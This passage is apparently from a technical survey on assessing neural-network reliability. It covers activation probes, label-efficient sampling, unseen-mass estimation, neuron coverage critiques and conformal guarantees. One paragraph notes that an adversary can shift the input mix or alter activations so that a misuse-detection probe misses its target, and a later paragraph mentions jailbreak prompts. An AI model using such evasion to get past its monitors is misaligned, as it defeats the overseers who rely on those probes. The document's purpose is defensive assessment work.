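| Novelty of images | input | 0.874 | 0.661 |
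| Novelty of activations | activations | 0.904 | 0.634 |
| Classifier trained on failures | activations | 0.930 | 0.896 |
| Progress probe | activations | 0.909 | 0.900 |
| Uncertainty of planned movements | output | 0.793 | 0.843 |
| Consistency of planned movements | output | 0.477 | 0.482 |

The novelty detector and the progress probe used the same activations, but only the novelty detector got much worse on unseen tasks. An unseen task looks unfamiliar whether or not the robot succeeds, so unfamiliarity is no longer a useful sign of failure, while progress towards the goal remains relevant. What a monitor had learned to recognise mattered more here than whether it used inputs, activations or outputs.

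The progress probe's AUROC may be partly due to run length, because failed runs fall further behind schedule simply by lasting longer if they continue until the time limit. The probe was worse than the novelty detector at identifying individual moments of failure on familiar tasks (0.788 against 0.888). At a 5% false-alarm rate, it had detected 19% of failures by the middle of a run and 64% by the end. On a physical robot, its AUROC for pouring coffee beans was 0.26, although Bhardwaj and colleagues had only 20 runs for each task.

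### What a measured miss rate supports

Let θ be the probability that the next input has the labelled property and m the probe's miss rate at a fixed threshold. The probability that the next input has the property and raises no alarm is then

θ · m.

If one prompt in 1,000 asks for help with a cyberattack and the probe misses 8.6% of such prompts, it will miss about 86 such requests per million prompts. The model may still refuse some of them, so the probability of a harmful answer may be lower.

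The miss rate applies to inputs like the labelled examples in the test. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 7 of 231 long prompts, based on the published percentage. If these were independent tests, they would support a miss rate below about 6% with 95% confidence. This bound applies to harmful requests about hacking placed before, within or after a large amount of harmless code. The true rate may be slightly higher because the researchers selected the design after comparing test results.

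The assessor has to weight the miss rate for each type of input by how often that type occurs in use. The same probe would miss about 10% of attacks if 90% were short, 9% multi-turn and 1% long, but about 17% if half were short and half multi-turn. Someone who wants to avoid detection can change this mixture, and activations can also be changed so that a probe misses its target. A miss rate measured on ordinary examples therefore gives no assurance against deliberate evasion.

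A probe that missed no cyberattacks would still provide no evidence about wrong drug doses or faulty calculations. A probe trained to recognise wrong answers comes closer to supporting a reliability claim. If a model answers 5% of questions wrongly and the probe misses 30% of those errors, 1.5% of all questions get a wrong answer without an alarm. But an assessor has to estimate the 5% from labelled answers to questions drawn from the operational profile, and would need those labelled answers even without a probe.

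## Failure rates by region and the probability of unseen regions

Labels are often the most expensive part of estimating reliability. A hospital that wants to know how well an image classifier works on its own patients may need a biopsy for each label. Activation regions can reduce the number of labels an assessor needs if they separate the inputs the network gets right from those it gets wrong. They also let the assessor estimate how much of the operational profile the tests have not reached.

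### Choosing which inputs to label

*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) considers an assessor who has collected many unlabelled inputs in operation but can label only n of them. The simplest method is to choose n at random and calculate the share that the network gets right. If H is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this estimate has variance Var(H)/n.

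Their alternative is based on structural coverage, the practice of testing conventional software until the tests have run every part of its code. Li and colleagues argue that this works partly because inputs that run the same part of a program tend to be all right or all wrong, so a few tests of each part are enough. For a network, they group inputs by activation instead. If Z is the region an input falls in, the law of total variance divides Var(H) into two parts:

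Var(H) = E[Var(H | Z)] + Var(E[H | Z]).

The first part is the average variance within regions, and the second is the variance between the regions' accuracies. If the sample contains each region in its operational proportion, the second part does not contribute to the error of the estimate. This is stratified sampling with proportional allocation, and using Z in this way is called conditioning.

Suppose region A receives 80% of inputs and has an error rate of 2%, while region B receives 20% and has an error rate of 42%. The overall error rate is 10%, so Var(H) is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Of this, 0.0644 is within the regions and 0.0256 is between them. A proportional sample of 72 inputs is therefore as precise as a random sample of 100. If both regions had the same error rate, the proportional sample would also need 100 inputs.

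*Rank-Reliable Teacher-Guided Fitness Approximation for Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026) proves that proportional allocation is at least as precise as random selection, and that splitting regions further never reduces the variance between them. Finer regions are therefore at least as good in principle, but a small sample cannot draw from thousands of regions in the right proportions.

Li and colleagues face an extreme version of this problem. They use the last hidden layer and divide each neuron's range into 20 intervals, which gives a layer of 100 neurons about 10¹³⁰ regions. They therefore match the distribution of each neuron separately. If Sᵢ(z) is the share of all collected inputs that fall in interval z of neuron i, and Tᵢ(z) is the share of the chosen inputs, they try to minimise the average cross-entropy over the d neurons,

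−(1/d) Σᵢ Σ_z Sᵢ(z) log Tᵢ(z),

which is lowest when the shares agree. They start with 30 random inputs, draw 300 random groups of five, and add the group that gives the lowest value. They repeat this until they have n inputs, then label them and calculate the share that the network got right. Li and colleagues call this estimate unbiased, but their argument requires the sample to match the combinations of intervals, which matching one neuron at a time does not guarantee.

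In 20 experiments with handwritten digits, road images and ImageNet, the method needed 38% to 71% as many labels as random selection to reach the same precision, with an average of 51%. These figures come from the measured error of the estimates, so they include any bias. The saving was smallest for the most accurate network, which got 98.7% of digits right.

Li and colleagues also tried grouping digits by the network's confidence. This needed only 20% to 38% as many labels as random selection when the network was well trained. But after they swapped the labels of two digits in the training data, it needed about three to four times as many. The method took only 20% of its labels from the most confident 80% of inputs. If confidence carried no information about errors, that allocation would give a variance of

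0.8²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.4 = 3.25

times that of random selection, which is close to the measured ratios of 2.9 to 3.8. The uneven allocation was therefore probably to blame, since proportional allocation could not have done worse than random selection.

Matching activations still halved the number of labels needed after the swap, but this was an easy case. Most errors would have been on the two swapped digits, and the last hidden layer of a digit classifier separates digits well. For ImageNet photographs at reduced resolution, the method needed 44% to 47% as many labels. These results are more convincing because nobody deliberately introduced the errors into particular classes.

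### Later methods and language models

*Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (2023) points out that when a network is very accurate, most of the labels in a representative sample only confirm right answers. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) introduces a method that selects inputs the network is likely to get wrong, then corrects the estimate for the uneven selection. *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compares five new sampling techniques with three earlier ones.

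Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate for a given number of labels. It assigns each region a number of labels proportional to the region's size multiplied by the standard deviation of H within it. In the example above, region B would get 47% of the labels instead of 20%, and 49 labels would give as precise an estimate as 100 random ones. But the assessor doesn't know the standard deviations before labelling, so has to estimate them.

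*AcTracer* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) does this for language models. For each prompt, it takes the hidden state of a middle layer just before the first token of the answer, then clusters these states into groups of equal size. As labels come in, it selects more prompts from the clusters where results vary most. Within each cluster, it chooses prompts whose distribution of confidence scores resembles that of the whole cluster.

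Across five models and eight tasks, this method had the lowest error in 26 of 32 combinations. The competing methods included the one from Li and colleagues. Using the last layer instead of a middle one increased the error by 22% on average. The number of clusters mattered more, and when Huang and colleagues replaced their automatic search with a fixed eight clusters, the error for Code Llama on HumanEval more than tripled.

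In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that many commercial models don't give users access to hidden states, and that choosing prompts by confidence does not guarantee an unbiased estimate. They instead ask a smaller model each question ten times and sort the questions into five groups by how much the answers differ in meaning. They then choose questions at random within each group, which keeps the estimate unbiased even if the smaller model is a poor guide to the model being tested.

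This saved 15% to 28% of labels, with an average of 22.9%. On a set of academic questions, the groups lowered the squared error by only 9% with proportional allocation, compared with 16% when allocation was based on the smaller model's consistency and 17% with the ideal Neyman allocation. Liu and colleagues did not run AcTracer on the same data, so it is unclear whether hidden states would have given better groups. They did adapt the approach in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) to longer answers, where it did no better than random selection.

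### When no test fails

Sampling methods like these help when a network makes enough errors for its error rate to vary visibly between regions. But safety claims often depend on a long series of tests without any failure. Dividing those tests by region can make the network look much less reliable.

Let p_j be the operational probability of region j, and spread n tests over m regions in proportion to use, so that region j gets n·p_j of them. If none fails, the Rule of Three limits the failure rate in region j to 3/(n·p_j). Weighting these limits by use and adding them up gives

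Σ p_j · 3/(n·p_j) = 3m/n.

The probabilities cancel, so the sum depends only on the number of regions. With 30,000 tests and 100 regions, the sum is 0.01, whereas the pooled bound of 3/n is 0.0001.

Both are valid upper limits, but the sum assumes that every region is at its own limit at once. If they were, each region would produce three failures on average and the whole series would produce 300, so a series without failures would be practically impossible. The assessor should therefore use the pooled bound. Partitioning improves on it only with further information or a change to the system.

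For example, suppose someone proves that the network is correct throughout regions that hold 90% of the operational probability. All 30,000 tests can then go to the other regions, and the bound falls to 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00001. The proofs for digit patterns would not be enough, because they establish only that the network's answer is constant.

Removing regions from use can also improve reliability. If 30 of 30,000 tests fail and 25 of the failures are in regions that receive 2% of inputs, sending inputs in those regions to a fallback that never fails would lower the observed failure probability from 0.1% to about 0.017%. The assessor then needs new tests to confirm the lower figure, since the regions chosen for their many failures may have had so many partly by chance.

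Allocating labels better helps if the assessor has reason to expect more failures in some regions than in others. A series without failures does not by itself provide such a reason.

### Reweighting for a new profile

Regional failure rates are also useful when the system moves to a new setting. If Op_new(P_j) is the probability of region j under the new profile, the new failure probability is

λ_new = Σ Op_new(P_j) λ_j.

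The assessor can estimate Op_new(P_j) from unlabelled logs and reuse the old λ_j. If the split between regions A and B changes from 80/20 to 60/40, the estimated error rate rises from 10% to 18%.

Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, address the same problem for confidence bounds. A simple bound follows from the calculation above. If n_j is the number of tests in region j, a series without failures has less than a 5% chance when Σ n_j λ_j is 3 or more. At 95% confidence, that sum is therefore below 3, and the new failure probability is below

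3 · max_j (Op_new(P_j) / n_j).

When the original tests followed the old profile, the bound is 3/n multiplied by the largest factor by which any region's share of use has grown. For example, if each of the 100 regions had 300 tests and one region grows from 1% to 5% of use, the bound rises from 0.0001 to 0.0005, which is still far below 0.01. For a region with no tests, the assessor has to add its entire new probability to the bound.

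All this assumes that the failure rate within each region stays the same. Suppose a region contains daytime images with a 1% error rate and night images with a 20% error rate. If 10% of its images are from the night, its error rate is 2.9%. If half are, its error rate is 10.5%. But the region's total share of inputs may not change, in which case reweighting still gives 2.9%. A network that maps day and night images to similar activations can put them in the same region, where reweighting doesn't detect a change in their proportions.

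*Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) reweights labelled examples using groups that people define, such as whether a review contains the word "not". The method requires that the groups capture every relevant change between the two settings, and that the correct answer for a given input be the same in both. It can't correct for a kind of input missing from the old data, because there are no labelled examples of it to reweight. When the groups captured the change completely, the method reduced estimation error by up to a factor of three compared with standard reweighting. With activation regions, people wouldn't have to define the groups, but it would be harder to judge whether the groups capture the relevant changes.

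### Estimating unseen mass

Reweighting fails for regions that no test has reached, so an assessor needs to know how likely the next input is to fall in one. This probability is the unseen mass. Alan Turing and Irving J. Good worked on its estimation at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). The Good–Turing estimate is

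f₁/n,

where f₁ is the number of regions that exactly one of the n inputs has reached. If 10,000 operational inputs produce 600 activation patterns that occur only once, the next input has about a 6% chance of producing a new pattern.

We can see why by leaving out each of the 10,000 inputs in turn and checking whether its pattern appears among the other 9,999. The pattern is missing for the 600 inputs where it occurs only once. That fraction, 6%, estimates the average unseen mass after 9,999 inputs, which is almost the same as after 10,000.

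*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) cites a proof that the estimate's average error is at most 1/n, and shows that its mean squared error is at most about 0.62/n for large samples, whatever the distribution. For 10,000 inputs, this means a typical error of at most 0.8 percentage points. If 200 other patterns occurred exactly twice, the paper's more detailed formula gives an error of about 0.3 points. The unseen mass itself also varies little between samples. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes a bound implying that it exceeds its average by 0.02 or more in fewer than 2% of samples of this size.

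These results require inputs drawn independently from the operational profile. If a log contained every image twice, f₁ and the estimate would both be zero, even if almost every new image had a new pattern.

An assessor with plenty of logs can also measure unseen mass directly, without labels, by recording the patterns in one batch and counting the inputs in a second batch that match none of them. The MNIST monitor's alarm rate of 7.66% at γ = 0 is essentially such a measurement.

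The pooled bound remains valid even when the unseen mass is large. If all 10,000 inputs in the example were tests and none failed, the bound is 0.0003, although the next input has a 6% chance of reaching a new region. The 600 inputs with unique patterns are evidence about how the network handles patterns that no other test has produced. It handled all 600 correctly, so its failure rate on such patterns is probably below 3/600, or 0.5%. Multiplying this by the 6% chance of reaching a new region gives 0.0003, the same as the pooled bound.

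### Blind-spot mass

One earlier input in a region is little evidence about its failure rate. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore count a region as supported only if at least τ inputs have reached it. They define

B_n(τ) = Σ P(x) · 1[N_n(x) < τ],

where P(x) is the probability of state x, N_n(x) is the number of the n inputs in that state, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Unseen mass is the case τ = 1.

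Pal and colleagues calculated B_n(5) for 1,674 short recordings from wrist-worn motion sensors and for 275 hospital admissions. Both results were 0.949, so about 95% of the estimated probability was in states with fewer than five examples. They conclude that poor coverage is a general property of deployed machine learning.

The figures depend heavily on how the researchers defined the states, which were hand-chosen conditions, not activation regions. For the admissions, a state was the first four digits of the main diagnosis code. For the sensors, it was a combination of activity, tilt and intensity of movement. If activity alone defined the sensor states, there would be only 12, of which at most 11 could have fewer than five recordings. Those 11 would hold at most 44 of the 1,674 recordings, or 2.6%. Dividing the same recordings more finely raised that share to 95%. In a public dataset from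 two people, adding tilt increased the number of observed states from 14 to 44, and adding intensity increased it to 78.

The datasets are also small. Only 14 of the 275 admissions were in states with five or more examples. A larger hospital database would probably give a much lower probability of unseen states with the same codes. In the public sensor data, each five-second recording overlaps the next by half, so the recordings are not independent.

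Although Pal and colleagues present f₁/n as the estimate for τ = 1, they computed their results with plug-in probabilities, which means that they set P(x) to N_n(x)/n. A state that never occurred then has a probability of zero, and B_n(1) is zero for any dataset. For higher thresholds, Good–Turing estimation can correct this. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) discusses its general form, which estimates the total probability of states seen exactly k times as (k + 1)·f_{k+1}/n. For τ = 5, this gives

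(f₁ + 2f₂ + 3f₃ + 4f₄ + 5f₅)/n,

whereas the plug-in calculation omits the last term and so gives a lower figure whenever some state occurs exactly five times.

Pal and colleagues also divide a system's accuracy into two parts:

accuracy = (1 − B) · accuracy in supported states + B · accuracy in the other states.

They call this a coverage-imposed ceiling, but the equation sets no limit unless we know something about accuracy in the poorly supported states. That accuracy can be high, as in the MNIST test at γ = 0, where the network correctly classified about 89% of the images with new patterns.

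The threshold of five is also low for a reliability claim. Five tests without a failure support only a failure rate below 45%.

### The dilemma of granularity

Smaller regions are more likely to have one correct answer and a uniform failure rate, but each contains fewer tests, and more regions contain no tests. The table shows how 10,000 independent tests would spread over equally probable regions if no test failed.

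| Regions | Average tests per region | 95% bound for a region with that many tests | Expected unseen mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.3% | almost 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 3% | almost 0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 26% | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 95% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | – | 90% |

The pooled bound is 0.03% in every row. Real regions are not equally probable, so some remain unseen even when the average number of tests per region is high.

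Complete on/off patterns are at the fine end of this scale. He, Lei and colleagues (*Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, 2021) recorded every neuron's state in several image networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that almost every training image had its own pattern. If the same were true of 10,000 operational images, f₁/n would be close to 1, and a list of known patterns would cover almost no new images. Very narrow networks put many images in the same region, but they also separated the classes less well.

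Similar patterns tend to belong to the same class. When He and colleagues classified MNIST images by their nearest recorded patterns, accuracy was between 98.6% and 99.5% for five large networks. This supports merging nearby patterns, as the MNIST monitor does. But merging has a drawback there too, because raising γ also raised the error rate inside the known regions.

The definition of the regions also affects estimates for text. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies f₁/n to groups of language-model output, with differently worded versions of the same content placed in separate groups. This increases the number of groups seen only once, so the paper treats the result as an upper bound on novelty. An estimate of unseen mass therefore means little without the definition of the regions.

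Errors may also be more common where tests are scarce. The 2023 survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* describes experiments in which networks often classified inputs from large activation regions correctly and inputs from small ones incorrectly. A region's size is its volume in the input space, which differs from the probability that an operational input falls in it. But if small regions also receive few inputs, assessors will have the least precise estimates for the regions with the highest failure rates.

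## Whether coverage of known regions supports a reliability claim

An assessor who knows the failure rate in each known region, and how often new inputs fall outside all of them, seems close to a claim about the whole system. The strongest argument for such a claim has five premises:

1. The system either assigns each operational input to a known region or flags it.
2. In each known region, the network fails on at most a share ε of the operational inputs.
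3. The tests that reached a region represent the operational inputs that will reach it.
4. Flagged inputs go to a fallback that fails with probability at most φ.
5. The network and its regions do not change.

If the system flags a share q of its inputs, the failure probability is then at most

(1 − q)ε + qφ.

To derive this, let p_j be the probability that the next input goes to region j without a flag, and let λ_j be the failure rate for such inputs. Every input goes to exactly one region or gets a flag, so the p_j add up to 1 − q, and

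failure probability ≤ Σ p_j λ_j + qφ ≤ (1 − q)ε + qφ.

The argument is valid, since no operational profile can satisfy the premises and exceed the bound.

Suppose a system flags 5% of its inputs, ε is 0.001 and φ is 0.01. The bound on the failure rate is then 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00145, or about one failure in 690 inputs. The fallback handles 5% of the inputs but contributes about a third of the bound. Flagging 10% of inputs would raise the bound to 0.0019, because the fallback in this example is less reliable than the network is in its known regions.

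The calculation uses only the sorting of inputs and the two limits. But the assessor cannot observe future failures and has to infer ε from tests on past inputs. That inference requires representative tests and an unchanged network.

### Objections to the premises, and replies

Software can guarantee that every input is either assigned to a region or flagged. A useless system that never flags anything can also meet this guarantee, as with the pattern monitors, but the premise only requires that every input be accounted for. Flagging the right inputs is harder. Cheng and colleagues point out in their 2023 tutorial that the correct answer is unavailable while a perception system is running, so the system can't detect its errors directly. It must rely on indirect signs, such as disagreement between sensors, violations of physical laws, sudden changes between images or unusual activations.

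Establishing the limit ε separately in every region takes many tests. For one region, an ε of 0.001 takes about 3,000 failure-free tests at 95% confidence. For 100 regions, each limit needs 99.95% confidence for all of them to hold at once with 95% confidence. That takes about 7,600 failure-free tests per region, or 760,000 in total. If the operational profile stays the same, the pooled bound is enough, and it takes only about 3,000 failure-free tests of accepted inputs. With the extra tests, the limit still holds if the frequency of each region changes.

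The premise that the tests are representative is harder to defend. As in the earlier example of day and night images, the mix of inputs inside a region can change while the region's share of use stays constant. Many test sets also come from a search for errors. Dong and colleagues distinguish such testing, which aims to find as many failures as possible, from testing that estimates how often failures occur in use. For a past period, an assessor can get representative tests by drawing them at random from that period's logs. For later periods, an assessor can compare new activations with the tested ones inside each region. This needs no labels, but it reveals only differences that the network has preserved. Analysis of the network can't establish whether next year's inputs will resemble this year's.

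The fallback may also fail more often on flagged inputs than on others. A person who rarely misreads a clear photograph may misread many taken in fog, and the fog may be what triggered the alarm. If φ were 0.05 instead of 0.01, the bound in the example would rise from 0.00145 to 0.00345. The fallback must also act in time. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a car that processes ten images a second and keeps moving between a perception error and the alarm, so even full braking may come too late. The best response is to test the fallback on flagged inputs under operating conditions. If it handles 300 of them without a failure, φ is below about 1% with 95% confidence. At a flag rate of 5%, collecting 300 flagged inputs takes about 6,000 uses.

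When developers change a network, the assessor has to repeat the tests. The regions must also stay fixed while the assessor measures them, because someone who draws the boundaries after seeing which tests passed can leave the failures outside, which makes the failure rate inside look lower than it is.

Cells in the input space need the same premises, but some are easier to meet with cells and others with activation regions.

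| Premise | Input cells | Activation regions |
|---|---|---|
| Every input goes to a known region or gets a flag | almost every photograph lands in an untested cell | many new inputs land in tested regions |
| The failure rate in each region is at most ε | one label can score every test in a cell if the classes are well separated | a region can be mixed, so each test may need its own label |
| The tests are representative | less important within a cell, where inputs are nearly identical | important within a region, where inputs can differ greatly |
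| The fallback fails with probability at most φ | same requirement | same requirement |
| The network and regions do not change | retraining changes the failure rates but not the cells | retraining changes both |

The two methods also share an unstated assumption, that the correct answer to a given input stays the same.

### Neuron coverage as a test criterion

Since failure rates for every region take so many tests, developers might prefer to count how many regions their tests have reached. This resembles structural coverage for conventional software. Measuring how much of a network's code the tests have run reveals little, because a single image runs nearly all of it. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold t:

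neuron coverage = (number of neurons n with out(n, x) > t for some test x) / (number of neurons),

where out(n, x) is the neuron's output for test x, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 within its layer. If the tests push four of six neurons above 0 but only one above 0.75, coverage is 67% at the lower threshold and 17% at the higher one. In three networks for handwritten digits, all 10,000 MNIST test images together covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons.

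Later criteria use finer regions. According to *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), DeepGauge divides the range of values that each neuron takes in training into k sections and counts the sections that tests reach. It also counts values above or below that range. Surprise coverage measures how far each test's activations are from those of the training data, divides the range of distances into intervals and counts the intervals that tests reach. Criteria that treat each neuron separately can be easy to satisfy. In a layer of 40 neurons, two tests could switch every neuron both on and off while reaching only two of about 1.1 trillion possible activation patterns.

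Critics soon questioned whether covering more neurons reveals more errors. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier coverage-guided tests probably found faults because they searched for adversarial examples, not because their coverage was high. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) summarises a study in which Yan and colleagues retrained networks on coverage-guided tests and found that higher coverage did not produce better networks.

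The best-known critique is *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* by Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020). They modified two standard attack algorithms to activate more neurons while altering images to make a network fail. They generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks and measured whether suites with higher coverage had more successful attacks. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 were negative. Suites with higher coverage also tended to contain less natural images, with 44 negative correlations between coverage and naturalness and one strong positive one.

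Most of the correlations with attack success were weak, whether positive or negative, so these results are better evidence that coverage is uninformative than that it does harm. Average attack success fell from 65% to 35% as the weight on activating more neurons rose from 0 to 100,000, perhaps partly because the algorithm had to pursue both goals at once. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the objective when generating tests, but they do not call it useless.

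One response was to design a better measure, Neural Coverage (NLC, 2023), based on how widely a layer's activations spread and how they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give a neuron the values +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with the values +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. NLC's designers proposed ignoring tests that lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images, the score varied by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so it can't indicate when a developer has tested enough.

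For language models, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, separated the effect of errors on coverage from the effect of new inputs. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered sets, one that the model still classified correctly and one that it misclassified. Both sets raised coverage, and the difference between them averaged only about 0.3 percentage points, so coverage responded mostly to novelty. It did reflect variety well, rising as expected in 30 of 33 combinations of model type and criterion when the researchers added more texts and then more classes.

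Coverage also helped find errors. Of 10,000 randomly altered texts, 1,589 changed the model's answer. The number rose to 2,045 when the generator kept building on texts that raised any of three coverage measures, but only to 1,604 when it used the original neuron coverage alone. *RACC* (2026) measures coverage over internal representations related to safety instead of individual neurons. In controlled tests, it identified effective jailbreak prompts, which are written to get past a model's safeguards, and its results were less distorted by invalid or repetitive prompts than those of neuron-level measures.

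A coverage measure doesn't estimate how often failures occur, even if it is excellent at finding them. One test is enough to cover a region, whether it passes or fails. Suppose there are 100 regions, and one of them receives 90% of operational inputs. The network fails on half of the inputs in that region and on none elsewhere, so its failure probability is 45%. A suite with one test per region still has an even chance of containing no failure. If 100 tests were drawn from the operational profile instead, about 90 would fall in the faulty region, and at least one would almost certainly fail.

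Selecting varied test inputs also does not establish a low failure rate. Kim and colleagues selected 40 images, one from each cluster, that by one measure represented the diversity of the whole CIFAR-10 test set. Forty tests without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 7%. Even that bound requires the tests to be a random sample of operational inputs, which images selected for variety are not.

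### Guarantees for one region at a time

Statisticians have studied what is needed to guarantee a failure rate in each region, mostly for conformal prediction. This method gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and guarantees that the set contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α. Statisticians call this probability "coverage", but it is unrelated to the share of regions that tests have reached. If a set that omits the correct answer counts as a failure, α corresponds to ε.

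The assessor scores labelled examples by how badly the model's prediction fits the correct answer. With 99 examples and an α of 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. The prediction set for a new input contains every answer that scores at or below the threshold. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the examples, its correct answer's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with theirs. The correct answer therefore has a 90% chance of being in the first 90 places, and so in the set, whatever the distribution.

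This guarantee is an average over all inputs. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example in which a doctor's predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, where success on easy prompts can offset failures on hard ones.

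No useful method can give the guarantee for every individual input without assumptions about the distribution. For a numerical prediction from continuous inputs, the intervals would have to be infinitely wide on average. Barber and colleagues studied a weaker guarantee, that predictions are right at least 95% of the time in every group that makes up at least 10% of inputs, however the group is defined. A method can meet it trivially by lowering its overall failure rate to 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, because even if every failure fell in one such group, that group's failure rate would be at most 5%. They prove that essentially no method can do better than this, so researchers have turned to other weaker versions of the guarantee. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists several.

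The guarantee becomes achievable when the assessor fixes a limited number of regions in advance and calculates a separate threshold for each. Each region needs at least 19 labelled examples for an α of 0.05 and at least 999 for an α of 0.001, so 100 regions at the stricter limit need at least 99,900.

A probe that developers fix in advance is easy to handle because it creates only two regions. But a guarantee for both sides of every possible linear boundary is no better than the trivial solution if the space has at least 2n + 1 dimensions, where n is the number of labelled examples. Assuming that activations vary continuously, 2,047 examples are therefore too few for a layer of 4,096 neurons. An assessor who chooses a boundary after seeing the results can't treat it as fixed in advance.

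Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, explain that a guarantee for every input is equivalent to one that holds under every possible reweighting of the inputs, and so under changes in use. If the assessor allows only changes in how often certain groups occur, exact guarantees are possible, even when the groups overlap. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) also proves a guarantee for changes in the groups' shares. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) lets an input belong partly to a group, with an error inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples per group. This could suit sparse-autoencoder features, since one prompt can activate several at different strengths.

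*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) applies regional limits to models that may decline to answer. Its method groups questions by subject label and estimated difficulty instead of activations, and declines questions instead of flagging inputs, but otherwise resembles the five-premise argument. For each group, it finds the loosest confidence threshold that keeps an upper bound on the error rate within a chosen limit, such as 10%. A question that fails its own group's threshold can still pass a broader group's threshold. The model declines to answer if the question passes none.

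The method requires higher confidence in each limit so that all the limits hold at once. With five groups and 95% overall confidence, each limit needs 99% confidence. For a 10% limit, this raises the minimum number of error-free answers per group from 29 to 44.

A single threshold for all questions exceeded the error limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of groups changed moderately. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, using a separate threshold for each group kept two of the three models within the limit in all 500 trials, but reduced the share of questions answered by 22 to 37 percentage points. This protection also depended on grouping questions by difficulty. Without difficulty in the grouping, violations returned to about 11% of trials, the same as with a single threshold. On the harder MMLU-Pro questions, one of those two models declined every question, and the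 other, Llama, still exceeded the limit slightly.

A fallback also has to handle the extra refused questions, and it can fail too. If it fails on 1% of the questions it receives, sending it another 30% of all questions adds 0.003 to the failure probability. That is small compared with an error limit of 10%, but about twice the entire bound of 0.00145 in the earlier example.

Salem and colleagues also measured how the guarantee changes when the regions depend on the data used to test them. Their standard version uses the same examples to set the narrow groups' thresholds and to determine which questions remain for the broader groups. This reuse weakens the guarantee by less than 1% on average, but by about 34% in the worst case on the small ARC set. Using separate examples for each level restores the exact guarantee but leaves fewer examples per group.

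### Four hard cases

A new kind of object can produce activations that fall in known regions. Suppose delivery robots start to appear in one of every 500 street images. The monitor flags 40% of these images, and the network misclassifies the robots in the rest. This adds 0.0012 to the failure probability, which nearly doubles the bound in the example. The tests no longer represent the inputs in the known regions where the robots' activations fall. An estimate of unseen mass would not detect this change, because those regions are not new.

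A network's confidence may not give a warning either. When Cheng and colleagues showed a digit classifier 10,000 pictures of clothing, it assigned a probability of at least 0.95 to some digit for about 4,000 of them. Flagging every untested input cell would catch the robots, but also almost every ordinary photograph. It is more practical to keep labelling a random sample of accepted inputs. About 2,500 labels would give a 95% chance of including at least one of these new failures.

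A sensor fault can produce ordinary activations. If a camera freezes and keeps sending its last image of an empty road, the network correctly reports that the image shows an empty road, even as a pedestrian steps in front of the car. The image lies in a well-tested activation region and, if anyone has tested such images, in a well-tested input cell. Checking either one can't detect the fault from this image alone, because the image doesn't show what is now in front of the car.

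Comparing successive images or adding a second sensor can reveal a sensor fault. Cheng and colleagues leave hardware faults to established safety engineering, such as the ISO 26262 standard for road vehicles. The assessor can then add the remaining risk to the failure probability as a separate term. If one image in 100,000 comes from an undetected fault, the failure probability rises by at most 0.00001. The evidence for that fault rate has to come from sensor tests.

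A model can become unreliable in a known region if the correct answer to a question changes after training. For example, a model may have correctly answered a question about a central bank's current interest rate in every test last year. If the bank has since changed the rate, the same prompt still produces the same activations and the same answer, which is now wrong. Input cells have the same problem, because the prompt hasn't changed. The guarantees of Gibbs and colleagues for changing inputs don't cover this case, because they assume that the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same.

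If 2% of questions have answers that can change, and a tenth of those answers change within a year, the failure probability can rise by 0.002, which is more than the original bound. Developers can give the labels an expiry date and retest or flag such questions after it passes. They can also have the system add current documents to the prompt so that the input changes along with the facts, but someone still has to test whether the model uses the documents correctly.

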